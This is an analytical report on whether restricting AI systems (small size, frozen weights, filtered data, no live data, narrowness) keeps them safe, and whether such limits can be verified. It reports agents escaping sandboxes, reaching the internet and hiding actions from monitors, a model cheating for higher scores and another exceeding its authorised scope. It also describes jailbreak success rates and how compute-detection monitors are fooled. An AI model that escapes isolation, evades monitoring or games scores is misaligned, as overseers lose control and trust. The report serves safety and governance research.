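The best public evidence on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading language models, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other half had only the internet.

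Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers on one task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

That result alone shows no benefit from the models, but other measures suggest a modest one. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a project needed three such tasks and the gains were independent, a factor of 1.4 on each would multiply the chance of finishing by about 2.7.

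The main result is only weak evidence that models have no effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, a model that doubled the odds of success, raising the share of people who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%, would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

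The trial also doesn't settle the question for 2026 models, because it ended in August 2025 and participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, biology tools and people's skill in using them are all improving. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. However, the trial may make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

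Catastrophic risk depends heavily on the few most capable and determined people. A trial of 153 volunteers can't show how a model affects one person in 10,000, even if it is repeated perfectly with current models.

### Why hacking is easier to test

Cyber tests come closer than biology tests to measuring the harm directly. An agent can carry out a whole attack itself, and testers can watch it do so on a copy of the target, whereas a person has to turn a model's biology advice into laboratory work.

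GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to develop attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened web browser.

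Exploiting a single flaw is only part of most serious attacks. AISI tests models on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, so success depends heavily on reliability at each step. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently and without retries, it completes all 32 about 3% of the time. This rises to 19% at 95% per step and 72% at 99%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so their overall success depends less sharply on per-step reliability. But better software around a released model could still raise reliability enough to turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does, which is a strong reason for a wide safety margin.

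### A model that can't and a model that won't

Developers now rely mostly on refusals and limits on access, which leave the dangerous ability in place. In Anthropic's latest release, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is widely available, but its classifiers block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and a different Claude model answers instead. Organisations can apply to use Mythos, which blocks less.

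Refusals have improved, but a high refusal rate is a much weaker assurance than a model's inability to help. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because attempts are not really independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches accounts for signs of abuse. The refusal rate can also fall from one version to the next. OpenAI had to adjust the refusals of its GPT-6.2 models after it found that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

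A company can sell a model without selling everything the model can do. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on open sale but planned to offer the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a small group that it had approved separately. An ordinary customer gets the restricted cyber abilities only by defeating the safeguards, although a thief who copied the weights could simply remove the safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* misses this distinction when it says that GPT-6.2 put cyber capabilities on open sale that OpenAI had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier, so banks must assume attackers have them too.

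Inability also protects against harm the system causes on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious user. They were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A developer has to switch off refusals to test the abilities they block, which leaves only isolation and monitoring as safeguards during the test.

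### Why releasing the weights changes the answer

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers has to consider what users can get it to do despite its safeguards. If the developer releases the weights, it also has to consider everything that anyone could ever modify the model to do. Casper and colleagues note that users can easily disable an external filter and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open models to remove their safeguards. They write that someone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model.

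The developer of an open-weight model also can't correct a mistake after release. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

An open-weight model therefore needs a lower limit on its capabilities and a wider safety margin than a closed one, and its developer should test it after fine-tuning it as an attacker would. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay in the model after release, although enough retraining can restore the knowledge.

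Open-weight models also limit how long a closed developer's safeguards can help. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, less than the 6 to 12 months in the older estimates that Casper and colleagues cite. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if hacking ability follows the same pattern as general ability, anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability by about January 2027. The lag could be longer for a particular skill, especially if open developers choose to leave it out of their models. Unless it is, refusals and vetting by closed developers mainly give people a few months to prepare.

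### The same knowledge protects people

The strongest practical objection to the ceiling is that defenders need the abilities it would rule out. A program that finds flaws in a browser is as useful to the people who repair it as to those who attack it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities. An engineer at Mozilla, Firefox's developer, said the model had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery results. OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage and should use it to fix as much as they can before attackers get the same tools. There is a similar conflict in biology, where research on how viruses infect cells can lead to vaccines as well as weapons.

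One reply is to give the ability only to people the developer has checked. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and for the life sciences, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-science model with "trust-based access". Restricting access keeps many of the benefits but gives up the eighth property, because the ability still exists and the checks can fail. It also excludes some legitimate users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some defensive work.

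Another reply is that the balance between attack and defence differs from field to field. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, so defenders gain a lot by finding a flaw first. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Almost every security team also needs to know how attacks work, whereas few doctors need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. The objection is therefore convincing against strict limits on hacking ability in general, but much less so against leaving a small body of weapons knowledge out of most models.

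A developer that respects a ceiling by itself may also lose customers to one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which could rise as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one of the shared metrics. The proposal mainly addresses loss of control. A model trained without virology would probably have almost the same perplexity on ordinary text as one trained thoroughly in it, so a limit on misuse would still need separate tests for each dangerous ability.

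## Do the properties add up?

The software, tools and data that people use with a model can restore what a property was meant to remove, even if a developer has checked the eight properties one at a time on the finished model and found them all in place. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. Inference gain comes from more computation during use, and systems gain comes from tools and other additions after the usual training. Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer lacked when testing, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

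### Putting back what a property removed

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model with frozen weights can keep learning through an external memory, which can grow however small the model is. The paper proposes two loops. One updates the agent's memories after each task, and the other uses task results to improve how the agent saves, finds and deletes memories. The paper presents this as a route towards recursive self-improvement, so adding such a memory system could get round the bans on both continual learning and self-improvement without changing any weights. But a growing memory fills with stale and conflicting entries, and old memories can become unreachable when newer ones rank above them. The paper's curves for how performance grows with memory are theoretical, so nobody yet knows how far this kind of learning can go.

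Running a small model many times can make it more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would fail on average after about 100 moves.

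Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its mistakes agree on the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The system completed it without an error.

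Voting reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often, even if it is wrong. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of the right move from 40% to 16%. Meyerson and colleagues also started with a task that, unlike most work, divides neatly into single moves.

Running many copies of a model improves its reasoning much more than its knowledge. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a model with 4 billion parameters write 16 solutions to each problem and then, over ten rounds, combine random groups of four into better ones. Its score rose from 43.9% to 73.2% on a mathematics competition, but only from 41.9% to 47.4% on graduate-level questions that need factual recall. With more rounds, accuracy approached the share of problems that at least one of the 16 attempts had solved. *Scaling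 Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) also reports a limit in models that predict how traffic will move, beyond which extra computing helps more when used for a larger model than for more samples from a small one.

People have a financial reason to use copies before they reach that limit. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters answered each school mathematics question four times and took the majority answer. It came within 4 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at 43% lower cost.

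Web search can supply the facts that copies can't. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when it appears in the prompt. If the agent also has a memory, it needs to find each document only once. Over many sessions it could rebuild much of the filtered subject outside its weights, where tests of the model alone would not detect it.

A mild optimiser can also become part of a strong one. If a program runs a quantiliser many times and keeps only the highest-scoring result, the quantiliser's random choice no longer gives much protection. Venkatraman and colleagues describe evolutionary loops in which a program scores many candidates and a language model produces new ones from the best. The loop maximises the score and drives the search for new solutions, even if the model by itself does neither.

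One objection is that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best demonstrations used leading models, including Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. They reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the highest level stays the same. Both points seem right. Additions can't turn any small model into a leading one, but they can take a model past a limit that it stayed within when its developer tested it. A developer therefore needs to claim a property for the whole system, including its memory, tools and number of attempts. Companies that run their own models can restrict all three, but nobody can do so for an open-weight model after release.

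### Properties that need each other, and properties that conflict

Some properties depend on others. Filtering training data keeps information out of a model only if the model stops learning afterwards, both in its weights and in its memory. A ban on self-improvement helps to protect most of the other properties, because an agent that can rewrite its own software could give itself a memory, a search tool or a loop that keeps the best of several results.

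Other properties interfere with each other. A system without live data can't discover that its information is wrong, and if it is also frozen, it can't keep a correction from a user. If 1% of the facts a system relies on went out of date each month, about 21% would be wrong after two years. Developers could keep the figure near 1% by connecting the system to a database that people check and update every month. But the database could bring back knowledge that developers had filtered out of the training data, so they would have to filter the database too.

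Small size can conflict with mild optimisation. A developer who chooses a smaller model may make up for the lost performance by generating many answers and keeping the one that scores highest, which optimises more strongly for that score.

### Safeguards that fail together

A participant in the original discussion objected that many of the proposed properties rely on breaking a system into parts that are each understandable and harmless. These properties share a weakness, because understandable parts can form a whole that nobody understands. The participant thought each property might still be worth having, but expected diminishing returns from adding more of the same kind and suggested looking instead for properties that address the shared weakness.

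The objection was aimed at a longer list, which included items such as readable reasoning and separate narrow tools. It also applies to the list of eight, though the properties on that list share a different idea. Nearly all of them withhold something from the system, such as size, knowledge, fresh data or the chance to change, and they may all fail if the system can do without what they withhold.

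Suppose five safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times (0.1^5). Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures have one common cause, which occurs 5% of the time and defeats all five. They then fail together at least 5% of the time, about 5,000 times as often.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
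|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | just over 5% |

With the common cause, the second safeguard provides nearly all of the benefit, and a sixth of the same kind would add almost nothing. But a safeguard that failed 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would cut the risk from 5% to 1.5%, even though it fails three times as often as each of the others.

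Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, draw the same lesson for research. They think it should often favour methods that fail in different conditions over methods that fail less often. They compared seven methods of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might make those methods fail. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into current training, but these three methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Bengio's Scientist AI had few of those weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it. Their comparison is exploratory and relies more on judgement than on experiment.

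They also found that very high or suddenly rising capability could defeat most of the seven methods. General capability is also the most likely common cause of failure for the eight properties. A more capable model can infer more of what its developers filtered out, and learn more about its situation from data that people have prepared. It can make better use of a memory, find loopholes that a weaker optimiser would miss, and contribute more to the design of its successor. It is also more likely to exceed the limit on misuse. In the calculation, the common cause has a fixed chance of 5%, but general capability rises with each generation of models.

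Freezing the weights probably stays the most effective of these properties as models become more capable, because a frozen model remains the one that people tested. But a very capable model might detect when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Theft of a model's weights could also make several properties fail at once, because the thief can retrain the model on the missing subject, give it a memory and run it in any loop.

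The tools that enforce the properties can also fail together. A developer might use language models to filter training data, check live input and monitor what the system does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If a developer uses similar models for all three checks, they may therefore protect the system little better than one check would.

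### Capable only where the task requires it

If general capability is the common cause, developers could try to limit it directly. A proposal called "bounded AI" would give a system the capabilities its task requires without those that would make it dangerous.

Its proponents imagine a space with one dimension for each ability. Some combinations of abilities would let a system cause unlimited harm that nobody could interrupt. The proponents use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the region where systems are too weak to do this but strong enough to be useful, and they conjecture that systems in this zone can deliver the main benefits of superintelligence. Such a system would be very strong in some abilities and weak in others.

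Because developers could misjudge where a system lies, the proponents add a second requirement, that people can interrupt it. The less certain developers are about a system's limits, the easier the system must be to interrupt. This requirement assumes that harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable. The proponents apply both requirements to the whole system, including its tools and monitoring, so the proposal accounts for gains that come from outside the model. They also want tighter limits on effects outside the system's field, where people have less control, than on effects inside it.

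The proposal works only if useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones. Its proponents point to the uneven abilities of models in early 2025, such as one that answered doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. This is weak evidence, because nobody chose those gaps and later training may close them. The evidence from humans is mixed. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of ability, but a person with dyscalculia can struggle with numbers and be good at everything else.

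The proponents accept that helpful and harmful abilities are hard to separate in some fields, including medical research and software for life-critical systems. They would not use a bounded system to automate AI safety research as a whole, because people understand that field too poorly to set limits, but it might do subtasks that people can check. Data filtering also works better on specialised knowledge than on general skills, so bounded AI looks most feasible for tasks that need few general skills.

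That is close to having a narrow domain, a property missing from the list of eight. Another participant in the original discussion thought it might be one of the most important. If a system can only design drugs, the main remaining risk is a familiar kind of misuse, such as by a terrorist who also has access to a high-security laboratory.

A system is narrow in this sense only if its abilities are narrow. A general model that a company uses only to answer questions about train tickets still has all its other abilities, and a user may find a way to use them. Narrow systems can also become parts of a broad one, as in Drexler's account of automated research.

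### Three systems compared

The table applies the eight properties, with narrowness added, to three systems. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The phone model is the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The third is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, working as an agent with tools.

| Property | AlphaFold 2 | Qwen3 on a phone | GPT-6.2 Astra as an agent |
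|---|---|---|---|
| Not too big | Yes | Yes | Size not publicly known; almost certainly no |
| No self-improvement | Yes | Yes, unless someone builds a system around it that does this | Probably no, because OpenAI uses its agents in its own research |
| No continual learning | Yes | Weights yes; memory depends on the app | Weights apparently yes; memory depends on the product |
| Curated training data | Yes, protein data | Extent not publicly known | Extent not publicly known |
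| No raw data from the environment | Mostly; it reads protein sequences | No, if it reads messages or web pages | No |
| Not curious | Yes | Not publicly known whether training rewarded novelty | Not publicly known whether training rewarded novelty |
| Does not maximise | Yes, when used only to predict | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated for a higher score |
| Not capable enough for catastrophic misuse | Probably, by itself | Probably, by itself | No, by OpenAI's own cybersecurity rating |
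| Narrow domain (not on the list) | Yes | No | No |

Counting the yes answers would give each property the same weight and hide the reasons behind them. AlphaFold 2 and the phone model probably both pass the test for catastrophic misuse, AlphaFold 2 because it does only one thing and the phone model because it does many things fairly badly. Better training could make the next phone model of the same size much more generally capable. A better version of AlphaFold 2 still couldn't break into a computer, though it might be more useful to someone designing a toxin.

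The scores also apply only to each system by itself. If GPT-6.2 Astra used AlphaFold 2 as a tool, AlphaFold 2's scores would not change, but the combination would have both the agent's general abilities and AlphaFold 2's ability to predict protein structures. It would be no safer than the agent alone, and it could be more dangerous if misused in biology.

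## Can the properties be checked, and what do they cost?

Outsiders often can't tell which of the eight properties a leading system has, which makes it harder to trust a developer's claims about them. A developer will also be reluctant to accept an expensive restriction if competitors can claim to follow it while ignoring it.

The table ranks the eight properties by how well an outsider could verify them if the developer grants some access but may be cheating. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could change places.

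| Rank | Property | What an outsider can check | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not too big | Records of chips and training runs, compared with power use | Hidden data centres; small or scattered runs |
| 2 | No continual learning | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Users can't see a hosted model's weights; memory can change separately |
| 3 | No raw data from the environment | Traffic into and out of the computers | Routes that nobody knew about |
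| 4 | Curated training data | The data set, and a rerun of parts of the training | Small undeclared additions |
| 5 | No self-improvement | Logs of who wrote code and ran experiments | Logs don't show who had the ideas |
| 6 | Not capable enough for catastrophic misuse | Tests by skilled attackers | Methods that the testers didn't try |
| 7 | Not curious | Training code, for novelty bonuses | Systems can seek information without a bonus |
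| 8 | Does not maximise | Training code; behaviour when the score changes | Different motives can produce the same behaviour |

### Counting chips and operations

To verify a limit on training compute, inspectors have to establish what the declared chips did and that no other chips did anything forbidden. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually be enough on its own to verify compliance, but expect that cheats could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

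A developer can prove that it did not carry out a large training run if it can account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the operations in all the verified jobs should add up to the data centre's total capacity. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed. In 30 days they perform about 10^25 operations. If inspectors can account for only 95% of these, the remaining 5% is about 5 × 10^23 operations a month. A secret run using that remainder could pass the cap in MIRI's draft treaty within two months, but would need about 19 months to reach the EU's threshold.

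Power meters could help detect training because thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange results, which makes their power use rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter outside a data centre. With a 1% false-alarm rate, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step substantially reduced detection. The most successful version escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small real training test it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

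These figures come from simulated power data. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the signal without slowing training. Inspectors would then have to meter the battery too, or move the meter closer to the chips.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a closer sensor on one real chip. The detector learned to recognise permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

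However, an operator could defeat the detector by secretly training while the inspectors recorded the permitted work. The alarm threshold was set so that 5% of these reference samples would exceed it. Once training made up about 5% of the samples, the threshold rose so high that training no longer set off the alarm. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 genuine ones, or 90 seconds in half an hour, completely hid a training run that shared the chip with permitted work. The detector still raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had failed.

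Developers can also spread training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the speed of connections between chips, which could block large training runs while still allowing a finished model to run. It finds many drawbacks, and distributed training already lets developers combine smaller groups of chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that could help each cloud provider recognise training on its own machines. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that uses thousands of leading chips for months. Size is therefore easiest to verify for the largest systems and much harder for small ones.

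### Is it still the same model?

A file's hash is a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone with a copy of the weights can check whether their copy matches the model that evaluators tested. This works well for open-weight models, but users of a hosted model see only its answers, so they can't do this check.

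They can't rely on its name either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a provider may change the weights, instructions, filters or search system behind a name, or give different versions to different users. The researchers used 69,600 observations of six models over two months to study an identification code that OpenAI supplies with its models' answers. None of the codes was stable enough to identify a tested system, even for dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because other parts of the service could have changed.

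Outsiders can look for changes in a model's probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the next token. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages:

S = average over tokens of |old mean − new mean|

If the means for two tokens move from −1.0 and −2.0 to −1.1 and −2.3, S is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. The researchers then shuffle the old and new samples many times to see how often chance produces a difference that large. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace supplied the necessary probabilities. The test was less effective with LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning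 that trains a small set of added weights. It also can't tell whether a change comes from new weights or new hardware.

When a service returns only text, *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A provider that knows the test could still tune the substitute to imitate the claimed model on the test questions. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore also consider secure hardware that certifies which system is running. Even a certified hash of the weights would not cover an external memory, which needs a separate record.

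### Data, isolation and AI-written research

An auditor can run a filter over a developer's whole data set, but also has to check that the developer trained on that data and nothing else. Rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training helps, although Baker and colleagues say that data designed to fool such checks is an unsolved problem. They think inspectors could verify a rule that covers 90% of the training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it. The retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used at most about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so an auditor who had accounted for 99.9% of the training could miss that much extra text.

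Inspectors could check that a system gets no raw data by monitoring its connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the main link between a data centre's computers and the outside world. This would catch only data sent over that link.

OpenAI's recent experience shows how hard it is to find every route. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI had its own agents attack its isolated training environments. The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood Research had verified the fixes,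 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A ban on self-improvement is harder to check, because a model designing its successor uses chips in much the same way as a model writing a shopping website. Logs can help. Git, a version-control system, identifies each saved change by a hash, which makes secret alterations to the history easier to detect. But the log records which account submitted a change, not whether a person or a model thought of it. A researcher could submit a model's work under their own name or approve its changes without reading them.

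Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal how people and AI systems really divide the work. Baker and colleagues note that whether this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. If AI does most of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

### Why an absence is hard to prove

A measurement of size only needs to be accurate enough to show whether a system is over a limit. But no number of failed attempts can prove that a model can't help anyone make a weapon, because a different user, tool or method might still succeed.

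If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 tests with no harmful answers, we can rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million such tests. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, but attackers look for methods that the testers missed.

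Motives are even harder to test, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind can't rule that out.

Evaluators can at least make a narrower claim about what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. Developers increasingly ask this question, according to Goemans and colleagues. Testers can try to refute a claim about what five skilled people could get a model to do with $100,000 and three months, but a claim that covers all people and all time is too broad to test.

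They can also test their own methods. In one of Kimpson's experiments, the detector had stopped working without any visible sign, but testing it on samples of known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17% of them. Testers of AI models could likewise train a copy of a model to hide an ability and see whether they can find that ability. Passing such a check would not be conclusive, because a detector with a corrupted reference still recognised ordinary training but missed disguised training.

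Regulators could also replace a rule about motives with one about code. Inspectors can check whether training includes a novelty bonus or an upper limit on reward, provided they can confirm that the developer used the code it showed them. But such a rule might miss the motives that matter, since a system can come to seek information or pursue a score even if no line of code specifies that goal.

### The argument that restricted systems will lose

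The researcher who started the original discussion thought a safer method would be nearly useless if its systems were far less capable than unsafe ones. Another participant said that a perfectly safe system would probably come too late if it arrived five years after the first self-improving general AI.

The writer Gwern gives reasons to expect such a gap in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only calculates or advises, leaving people to decide what to do with its answers, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and because acting makes them more intelligent.

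The first reason is partly about speed. If a person takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process. Keeping the person also slows the process by a larger factor as the machine improves. Suppose a system reads a page in 5 seconds, but a person must first spend two minutes checking the page. Each page then takes 25 times as long as it would without the check. If a later model reads a page in half a second, each page takes 241 times as long.

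The second reason is that an agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think and when to search for more information. These choices improve its answers even when its only task is prediction. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Several of the eight properties would rule out these advantages. Searching the web brings in raw data, saving notes for later is a form of continual learning, and choosing surprising examples resembles curiosity.

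One objection is that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting fixed data, so tools and agents may specialise instead of competing. For example, a developer could put a fairly simple agent on top of a large predictor. This weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence but not the claim about usefulness, because the combined system is still an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that companies build agents because customers want them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, since it may be its owner's most effective resource.

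### What restrictions cost, and who can afford them

The measured drawbacks of the properties differ greatly in size. The filtering classifier in *Deep Ignorance* needed less than 1% as much compute as the training itself, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 lost more than a third of its successes in the banking experiment when it had no memory or corrections. Isolation has drawbacks too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. This evidence doesn't show what developers would give up by combining all eight properties in a leading model.

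Regulation can remove much of the competitive disadvantage by imposing the same restriction on everyone. This works best for properties that inspectors can verify, because a company that breaks an unverifiable rule gains an advantage over one that obeys it. A limit on training compute is therefore a better candidate for an international agreement than a ban on maximising, even if maximising is more dangerous.

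Many products also need only a narrow system. A laboratory that wants to predict protein structures has little reason to pay for a system that can also browse the web and write software. Gwern accepts that law and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. But even if narrow systems sell well, somebody else may still build a general one.

A developer with a lead can give up some of it for safety. A two-week delay is about an eighth of the four-month gap that Epoch AI estimated between the best closed and open models. The same delay could erase a company's whole lead over a closer rival, and a permanent restriction could set the company back further each year.

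### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic changed its policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence for the competitive argument, because the company made its restraint depend on how far ahead it was.

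OpenAI paused some of its training only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer than the two weeks, while smaller runs continued. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, so OpenAI adopted a version of the fifth property for its training environment, though not for its products.

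OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company later released GPT-6.2.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

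These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. They are much weaker evidence that companies would accept permanent limits, since the pauses were temporary and followed visible failures. The one step Anthropic took alone is also a far smaller sacrifice than slowing down while others continue.

### Which properties the law reaches

Current laws deal most directly with size, through compute thresholds, and with the risk of misuse, through safety plans, testing and incident reports. They do less about training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training processes and how they manage data, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, but this requirement doesn't make developers remove dangerous material.

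The EU's AI Act partly covers systems that change after release. Under Article 43, a system in a high-risk use, such as hiring, needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. This exception suits a system that updates its sales forecasts every month better than one that might learn anything from its users. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. For general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice calls for monitoring after release, according to Goemans and colleagues.

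According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose and justify a "substantial modification". But a model that learns continually could make thousands of small changes, none of which seems substantial on its own. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to freeze their models.

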